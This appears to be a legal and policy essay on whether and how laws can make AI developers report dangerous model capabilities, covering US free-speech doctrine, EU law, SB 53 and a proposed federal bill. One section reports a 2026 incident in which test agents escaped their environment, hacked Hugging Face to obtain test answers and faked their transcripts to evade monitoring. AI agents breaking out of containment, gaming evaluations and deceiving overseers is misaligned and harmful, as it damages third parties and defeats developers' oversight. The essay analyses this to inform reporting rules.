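A compulsory report is speech, so a developer could also challenge the duty to report under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts apply one of three tests. Under *strict scrutiny*, the default when a government dictates what someone says, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, which courts use for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

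The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which lets a government require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's purpose and not unduly burdensome. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule for lawyers who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost. The rule required those lawyers to add that clients might still owe court costs.

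In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore many AI companies, blocked parts of two state laws that required companies to report more than facts. One of them, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, made online businesses assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to give opinions about harm. Companies had to give these assessments only to the state's attorney general, on request, and the state would have kept them confidential, so even a confidential report can raise a First Amendment problem. But the judges mainly objected that California had made companies judge which speech was bad for children, so they left room for other duties to measure and report risk to the government.

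*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but objected to making companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". An attack on a hospital is not such a topic, and a developer that reports how often its model completed a simulated attack takes no position on what people should be allowed to say.

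Scientific disputes can also make a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit allowed the city of Berkeley to make shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to radiation above federal guidelines. But in 2023 it ruled against a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. The state had relied on the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which lists hazards rather than risks. Most regulators had not found that glyphosate caused cancer, and the judges thought the warning would mislead shoppers. Public warnings about AI capabilities could face the same objection. But an official who receives the test conditions with the result is less likely than a shopper to mistake a hazard for a risk.

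The Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from forecasts more clearly in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November 2026. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report emissions from their own operations ("Scope 1"), from the energy they buy ("Scope 2"), and later from suppliers, customers and others ("Scope 3"). SB 261 requires a report every two years on how climate change could affect a company's finances.

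According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated the Scope 1 and 2 requirements as commercial speech and thought they would probably survive because they concern facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. It held that the Scope 3 requirements, which depend on what many third parties do, were not commercial speech and would probably fail strict scrutiny. SB 261 would probably fail too because it requires companies to make predictive and subjective judgements, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains.

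A developer's own test results are much like Scope 1 emissions, because a company can measure either without predicting what strangers will do. An estimate of misuse likelihood is a forecast of third parties' conduct, so it has the features that the judges objected to in both Scope 3 and SB 261. Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026), written before the ruling, pointed out that SB 261 made companies choose assumptions, time periods and thresholds even when they started from facts. The developer in the hospital example has to make the same kinds of choices when it guesses how many people would try an attack within a year.

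A purely factual inventory would therefore be easier to defend than a compulsory likelihood estimate. Lawmakers could lose this advantage if the form made developers certify that a model is "dangerous", because that is an opinion. Developers could instead report only facts, such as "our model completed the attack in six of ten attempts", and the authority could decide whether to label the model dangerous.

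A court might also uphold a requirement to estimate the probability. The majority in *Sanchez* saw climate policy as contested and partly ideological, but a state could argue that the probability of a hospital attack is a technical question. US securities law has long required listed companies to describe the main risks to their business, which also involves judgement about the future. But a developer could reply that those companies know far more about their own business than it knows about attackers.

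*Sanchez* is only a ruling on preliminary injunctions, so the judges decided who was likely to win. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked all of SB 253, reasoning that emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. The lower court still has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, WilmerHale warns, the factual requirements could be blocked too. A legislature that required a test report and a likelihood estimate in the same statute would run a similar risk unless it made clear that the report should still be required if a court struck down the estimate.

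### The first ruling on an AI disclosure law

Courts have also begun to consider disclosure duties for AI companies, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) set out what developers must publish. Elon Musk's xAI sued and asked for an injunction, which District Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test and found it too early to say whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He also warned that xAI might still win the case.

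xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. They had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

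Even if California wins, the ruling might not protect a requirement to file confidential capability reports. Bernal's reasoning depended on customers reading the summaries, and the majority's reasoning in *Sanchez* depended on investors reading the emissions data. If only an authority reads the report, nobody uses it to decide whether to buy a model or shares, so a developer could argue that it isn't commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applies. Publishing the report would avoid this argument but could show attackers which model to use.

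Case law offers some support for requiring confidential reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to disclosing its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The D.C. Circuit rejected its First Amendment claim against disclosure to the commission, partly because the commission was the only audience. The Ninth Circuit was much less accepting of confidential reports in *NetChoice*, though that case involved opinions about harmful speech rather than a list of shares.

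If a court applied strict scrutiny, it would very probably accept preventing mass deaths as a compelling interest. The government would then have to explain why it could not get the information in a way that burdens speech less, such as by testing the models itself. If it had no access to unreleased models, it would have a fairly good answer, because it cannot test a model it does not know about. The judges in *Sanchez* were not persuaded that California should have made its own emissions estimates, but they were applying intermediate scrutiny.

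Confidentiality would help with a different objection, that the law would destroy trade secrets. xAI also challenged AB 2013 on this ground under the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes. A developer would have a harder time making this claim about a success rate that only an authority sees, especially if the law does not ask how the developer trained the model.

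### When a reporting duty is too vague to enforce

American courts will not let a government punish someone for breaking a rule that does not give fair notice of what it requires. A duty to report any capability that "could enable serious harm" might have this problem, because almost any capability could help some criminal. If a developer reported everything that might count, its important findings would be hard to find among the trivial ones.

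How precise a rule must be depends on what it regulates and what penalties it carries. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses can plan ahead and ask officials what a rule means, and in rules with civil penalties. It noted that a rule is fairer if it punishes only people who knowingly break it, and it demanded more precision of rules that threaten free speech. A duty to report dangerous capabilities regulates businesses but also makes them speak, so a developer challenging the duty and an authority defending it could both find support in the case.

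A law can refer to risk without being too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and then decide how risky it was. The Court had no general objection to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A developer required to report whether its model "could enable serious harm" would similarly have to imagine a typical attacker and target. If it instead had to report whether the model completed a specified test, it could check the logs.

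Companies can also escape a fine under a rule that a court considers valid. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's reading of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled a $25,000 fine because the company could not have known from the text that EPA would read them that way. Under a vague capability rule, an authority could therefore require a developer to report future network-attack results but be unable to punish it for not reporting earlier ones.

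Definitions do not end these disputes. xAI also complained that AB 2013 was vague about the words "dataset" and "data point", according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026). The argument did not win xAI an injunction, but it suggests that developers will contest terms much more ordinary than "serious harm".

### Proportionality and precaution in the EU

In the European Union, a developer challenging the requirement would probably rely on *proportionality*. This principle requires that a measure be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary, and that its disadvantages not outweigh its benefits. EU courts give lawmakers wide discretion on complex political and technical questions, and annul a law on this ground only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Reporting tests that the developer has already done is a small burden compared with a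 ban.

The *precautionary principle* lets authorities act against a possible danger before scientists have established how serious it is. The EU treaties mention it for the environment, and the courts have extended it to public health. The EU's Court of First Instance made clear in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99, 2002) that the principle doesn't allow authorities to act on just any fear.

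Farmers had been adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned this use because bacteria in the animals might develop resistance and pass it on to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health, but the court upheld the ban. It held that a preventive measure can't rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that science does not support. But it also held that the EU did not have to wait for conclusive proof, and could depart from the committee's opinion if it had good scientific reasons.

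The test for applying the precautionary principle concerns the quality of the evidence for a danger, and authorities can meet it without a numerical probability. A completed attack in a simulation is experimental evidence that the capability exists, so a report about it would not be purely hypothetical. It is less clear whether the principle covers deliberate misuse at all, because *Pfizer* was about bacteria, which do not act with intent. However, lawmakers may not need the principle for a reporting duty, since they would be collecting evidence rather than banning a product.

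In November 2025 the EU's General Court, the successor to the court that decided *Pfizer*, dismissed Amazon's challenge to its classification as a very large online platform. Platforms with at least 45 million users fall into this class and must assess and report on risks. The court accepted that EU lawmakers could treat platforms of that size as a possible source of risk to society, without proof that each one was likely to cause harm.

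In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could make a company provide facts and documents, even if they could be used against it, but could not force it to give answers that admitted wrongdoing. Under this rule, a developer might object to a form that asked whether its safeguards were legally inadequate, but it would have little basis for refusing to report a test result.

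### What governments can require now

In the United States, a legislature does not need an estimate of misuse before it creates a reporting duty. When no special constitutional right is at stake, the Supreme Court allows a law to rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data" (*FCC v. Beach Communications*, 1993). Because a report is speech, lawmakers would do well to go beyond speculation and collect evidence that capability reports help, as California did for emissions reports. The judges in *Sanchez* gave weight to studies finding that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI capability reports, so lawmakers would have to argue from how such reports could be used.

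Existing agencies have less freedom because they can demand only what Congress has authorised. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect AI test results under a defence-production law. It would have to persuade a court that Congress had given it this power. The EPA could not use its power to require chemical testing on an AI model, however dangerous.

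The FTC has a broader power to order companies to file special reports about their business, which it used in September 2025 to question seven companies about AI companion chatbots. It could also question named developers about capability tests. This would be a poor substitute for a standing duty to report, though, because a developer that finds a new capability the week after it replies might not have to report it until the FTC asks again.

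None of these courts has decided whether a government can make a company report a dangerous AI capability. A judge would first have to decide whether a confidential report about an unreleased model is commercial speech, and whether a success rate is still a plain fact when testers chose the task, computing budget and number of attempts. The developer in the example would probably contest both points, and it would have a stronger case if it also had to estimate how likely someone was to attack a hospital.

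## What must AI developers report under laws already passed?

Courts would probably let a legislature require capability reports without an estimate of how likely misuse is, but the legislatures that have passed AI laws have mostly required something else. Neither EU nor Californian law clearly requires the developer in the earlier example to tell an authority, as soon as the test ends, that its model took over a simulated company network. An EU notification duty comes close, but it usually depends on how much computing power was used to train the model. California's reports cover risk assessments and incidents.

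| Law and duty | What starts it | What the developer reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Type of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Information showing that the model meets the condition | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Capability, usually inferred from computing power |
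| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the voluntary Code of Practice | A provider puts such a model on the EU market | Test results, risk estimates and safeguards | By the time the model goes on the market | Same | Risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Relevant information and possible remedies | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | Same | Incident |
| California SB 53, transparency report | Release of a new or substantially changed model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | On or before release | $1 million per violation | Risk |
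| California SB 53, internal use | A regular schedule | A summary of any assessment of risk from the company's own use | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation | Risk |
| California SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | Date, short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Incident |
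| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A serious safety incident | A report of the incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Incident |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Training compute above a limit set by decree | Results of the company's risk management | Left to ministry rules | 30 million won, for ignoring a corrective order | Risk |

### Europe's notice of a powerful model

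The EU AI Act's main notification duty does not depend on the probability of harm, although Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of that probability and the severity of the harm. The duty covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

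Once a model meets this condition, its provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* (official online text as of July 2026), the two weeks start earlier if the provider already knows that the model will meet the condition. For example, a hypothetical company books 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion training operations a second. Together they would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. If the company plans to train for three months, it knows before it starts that it will pass that number, so the notice is due long before anybody can test the finished model.

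A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must send its arguments with the notification, so disagreeing doesn't delay the notice. The arguments must show that the model's "specific characteristics" keep it from presenting systemic risks, which are roughly dangers large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. For example, a provider might point to the model's poor results on standard tests. Arguing that few people want to attack hospitals would be weaker, because that isn't a characteristic of the model. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its classification.

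Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, and the Commission does not have to show that anyone is likely to misuse the model. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer must then wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Hospital security staff could learn from the list that a model is powerful, but not whether it can break into networks.

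The notification has the same weakness, because it only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For most models, that could be a figure for computing power. The developer in the example probably sent its notice months before the simulated attack, and Article 52 does not require another one after the developer gets the result.

### Risk estimates under the EU's Code of Practice

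Article 55 also requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents, and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. It does not explain how to estimate a probability. The detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The Code allows estimates in words as well as numbers, so the developer could describe a hospital shutdown as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. Its invented figures put the likelihood anywhere between 0.1% and 63%, and it could defend "unlikely" for most of that range. Developers can therefore comply easily, even though they can rarely make the estimate the Code calls for. Officials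 will usually learn more from the evidence behind the answer than from the answer itself.

Signatories also decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept. The Code requires them to define these levels by what a model can do, and lets them add probability estimates. In practice, these levels are close to the capability thresholds companies already use.

Each signatory to the Code sends a report on its model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the Code expects test results for a "fully elicited" model. A signatory that made little effort to bring out its model's abilities would not meet this expectation, so a test that finds no dangerous capability is more informative.

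The AI Office should therefore learn about the simulated attack, but perhaps only when the developer releases the model. If the test took place six weeks before release, the office loses six weeks it could have used to warn hospitals. If the developer keeps the model for its own staff, a report may never be due, because it is unclear how far the Act applies to models that are not on the EU market.

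### What SB 53 requires in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to *large frontier developers*, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The central term is "catastrophic risk". This is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

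- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere. An attack on a hospital would count only if it could cause harm on this scale and the model acted largely by itself. If a criminal used the model as an assistant and checked each step, the attack would probably not count, even if it killed as many patients.

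Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework* that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. It must describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose such a risk, the safeguards they apply, and how they review both before releasing a model. Developers, not the state, set the thresholds, so one company could treat the simulated network attack as a warning sign while another could wait until its model had successfully attacked a well-defended network.

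When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers. The public could learn of the simulated attack at release, though the developer may remove details to protect security or trade secrets. The law doesn't require the developer to send the state a separate notice of the result when the test ends.

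Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for the state's reporting portal, lists two kinds of report to the state, critical safety incidents and summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Internal use matters because a company's own staff may work with a powerful model for months before its release. The summary is due on a schedule and covers what might go wrong when the company uses the model, such as the model getting around oversight, but not what criminals might do with the model after its release.

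SB 53 does not require developers to estimate the probability of harm. Its phrase "foreseeable and material" calls for a rough judgement that a harm is more than a remote possibility, but the statute gives no number or method for making that judgement. A developer can comply with a few paragraphs of reasoning. Any number it does publish is subject to the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because experts' estimates differ so widely, the state would struggle to prove that a low figure was unreasonable.

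The four kinds of critical safety incident are much narrower than the term suggests:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

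The simulated attack is none of these.

SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its fines apply only to large ones. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its annual revenue.

Employees may be able to tell the state things that their company doesn't have to report. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff for warning the state attorney general or a federal authority if those employees reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A tester who thought the simulated attack met that standard could report it without waiting for an incident. But the law only protects employees who choose to report, so a state can't rely on them to do so.

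### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California's deadline is 15 days. New York's shorter deadline applies only to incidents, so it doesn't speed up reporting of a worrying test result that doesn't count as one.

Illinois passed its own act in 2026, with most duties starting in 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes both states' laws as inspired by SB 53. It defends SB 53's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules by having companies disclose what they know and letting government check it. This is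 a good reason to require reports before anyone can estimate how likely misuse is. It is also a reason to ask for test results directly, because they are the best evidence developers have.

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold, set by decree at 10²⁶ operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The Act does not separately require them to report a newly found capability. A company can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but only after it has ignored an order to correct a problem.

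### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To find the limits of the models' abilities, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous actions, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. One agent found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to the test environment and used it to reach the internet. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the agents then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to find the test answers.

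About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved took part in the attack. According to California's later complaint, it lasted about two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026) but caused no physical damage.

OpenAI notified the European Commission, which confirmed receipt on 23 July. It is less clear whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to do so. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI finds that only harm to property could plausibly apply, and that "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects.

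The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice fill some of this gap by also treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines mention breaches "related to the model", which apparently includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since one of their examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was covered. This reading fits the purpose of the rule, since officials need to know when a model breaks into somebody else's systems. However, neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

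The other problem is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the internal model that did most of the damage was never meant for public release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was released on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI then had to include the internal model in its report. If only the internal model had been involved, a company would have had a respectable legal argument for not reporting the incident.

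Other incidents show how much reporting depends on a company's own interpretation. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on this incident. OpenAI did file a report after thousands of its agents used DseWiki, a German website for developers, as a noticeboard between May and July.

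The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). In October it disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. The Commission had not announced any breach or fine by then, and legal experts still disagreed about whether the Act covers tests before a model's release.

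Under California's law, the attack probably met none of the first three definitions of a critical safety incident, because it caused no deaths or injuries and nothing near $1 billion in damage. The fourth might apply because some agents faked their own transcripts, which looks like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. But OpenAI would have had to report the faked transcripts only if they showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which is debatable. It is also not publicly known whether the internal model used enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

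On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with mostly public information and withholding the full set of incidents it knows about.

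According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with such behaviour, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the allegations, but if the figures are right, the state learned of most of these incidents through an investigation rather than from public disclosure.

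Bonta also alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous before it put them in a flawed test environment. If so, a capability notification would have been due before the attack, when officials could still have asked how the company planned to contain the models.

### How a developer can limit what California learns

LawAI has also listed defects in SB 53 and recommended amendments. Its main complaint is that three of the four incident categories apply only after serious harm. For example, if a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it unless somebody died or was injured. The fourth category depends on whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk, which LawAI thinks a developer can't judge with confidence.

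The reports companies file may contain very little. An incident report needs only a "short and plain" description, later corrections are optional, and SB 53 gives the state no power to demand a technical investigation.

The summaries of internal-use assessments could reveal dangers earlier, but, as LawAI points out, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly. The framework requirement limits this a little, because a large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use and can be fined for not following it. But a company that promised only a light assessment could find little and still comply in full. It would have less to report than a more careful rival, and officials might think its models were safer.

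LawAI would require developers to report several kinds of events whether or not they cause harm, including unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. A company would not need to estimate risk before reporting these events, because it would only have to determine whether they happened. LawAI also wants developers to report near misses and to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid the duty by not looking for them. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because more efficient training may soon produce dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

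Under these amendments, developers would clearly have to report the attack on Hugging Face. The simulated attack still would not count as an incident, but another LawAI proposal, which is very close to a capability notification, would cover it. Large developers would send the state a quarterly risk report, in which they would have to disclose any conclusion that a model was, or probably would be, capable enough to create a catastrophic risk.

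The weak point is that a developer who finds a dangerous capability the day after filing could wait almost three months to report it. At the pace AISI measured for cyber tasks, models could by then handle tasks more than 50% longer. LawAI would require an update within 24 hours if a risk "substantially exceeds" the level last reported, but a developer can't apply that test without judging how large the risk is. It would be simpler to start the 24 hours when the developer finds the capability.

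### California's plan to widen reporting

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's incidents by signing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed state agencies to recommend changes to AI safety law by 16 November. On reporting, the order asked them to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". It did not ask for a duty to report dangerous capabilities, although it mentioned individuals' apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that supporters of stricter rules had wanted a lower threshold for incident reports to cover events like the summer's hacks.

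The agencies' recommendations came out in November. They would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

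The most important change for capabilities is independent testing. Licensed organisations would test models during training, development and use, and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If such an organisation ran the simulated network attack, the state could learn the result even if the developer didn't think it was worth reporting. How soon the state learned it would depend on when the findings were due.

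Outside testers can also be reluctant to upset a company. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies to get more work. The recommendations suggest that the state could assign testers instead of letting developers hire them. This would reduce the pressure, though testers would still depend on developers for access to the model.

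The recommendations aren't binding, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. SB 53's original definitions and deadlines apply until the legislature acts.

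### Voluntary promises

Some developers have promised to tell governments more than the law requires. In 2023, leading US companies told the White House that they would work towards sharing information with governments about dangerous or emerging capabilities. Anthropic went further in the October 2024 version of its safety policy, promising to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A company with that policy could find a dangerous capability and tell nobody if it decided that its safeguards were good enough.

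OpenAI has since published a framework that, according to LawAI, shows it is willing to share information voluntarily, and has called for common global standards for incident reports. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) reports that the company also planned standards for when and how to disclose incidents like the one on DseWiki. These efforts mainly concern what models have already done.

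SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a large developer's published framework says it will tell the government when a model reaches a certain capability, California can fine the developer for failing to do so. The developer can delete the promise if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises early notice therefore takes on a legal risk that competitors can avoid by never making the promise.

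## How can a rule define a reportable capability without asking for likelihood?

If a law required early notice from every frontier developer, none of them could gain by staying silent. Lawmakers would then have to define what a developer must report. The most direct attempt so far is the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026. The bill covers capabilities as well as incidents, and a developer that reports a capability doesn't have to estimate how likely misuse is.

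### The AI Incident Reporting Act, clause by clause

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that meet them. If the department designated models one at a time, a developer with a new, unreleased model would not have to report anything, because the department can't designate a model it doesn't know about. A regulation covering every model above a stated threshold would avoid this problem.

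Two of the reportable capabilities concern misuse. The first "could materially enable or accelerate" cyberattacks on important software, widely used digital infrastructure, industrial systems or critical infrastructure. The second could do the same for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons by helping people who would otherwise lack the ability. Each is reportable only at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety.

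Because the bill uses the word "could", a developer only has to consider what might happen if somebody used the capability, not how many people want to use it. The phrase "serious risks" still requires a rough judgement that the harm is plausible, and the bill defines neither "serious" nor "materially". The department would have to explain these terms in guidelines, also within 180 days. The developer in the hospital example would probably have to report its simulated attack, since hospitals are critical infrastructure and the model did by itself work that would take a human about 20 hours.

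A third clause covers models that can speed up or automate AI research, but only if the model has shown this "when unprompted". A model that invents a better training method because an engineer asked it to would fall outside the clause. Engineers normally do ask, so the clause would miss most of the cases it seems meant to cover. The cyber and weapons clauses contain neither the word "unprompted" nor the bill's exception for deceptive behaviour, which a developer need not report if it appeared only in a test designed to provoke it. A dangerous cyber capability must therefore be reported even if testers told the model to attack.

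The developer must report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes", that reportable activity "has occurred". This wording suits a theft, which happens on a particular day, but a capability may have no single date. A model may acquire it in the third week of training and show it in a test two months later, and staff may recognise it only when somebody reads the logs. A developer could argue that nothing has "occurred" until someone uses the capability. A court would probably reject this, because it would leave the cyber and weapons clauses with almost no effect, and because the bill elsewhere calls for the date when the developer "discovered the relevant information". Lawmakers could remove the doubt by starting the seven days when the developer knows or reasonably believes that a model *has* a listed capability.

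In its report, the developer must describe the incident, behaviour or capability and state when it discovered it. It must also identify any known or suspected attacker, weakness or failed safeguard, and any known or reasonably suspected implications for national security or public safety. It has to provide all of this only "to the extent known" when it files, so it can comply without knowing who might attack a hospital. The developer must add important new information in later reports as it becomes available, and the department has to design the system so that companies can file before they have all the facts.

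The contents clause does not mention test conditions. A developer could write that its model "can compromise company networks" without giving the number of attempts, the computing budget, or whether the network had defenders. The clause requiring a "detailed description" may cover some of this, and the Secretary can ask for more. It would be safer for the statute to require developers to report the test conditions, because an official can't interpret the result without them.

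### A user's good intentions as luck

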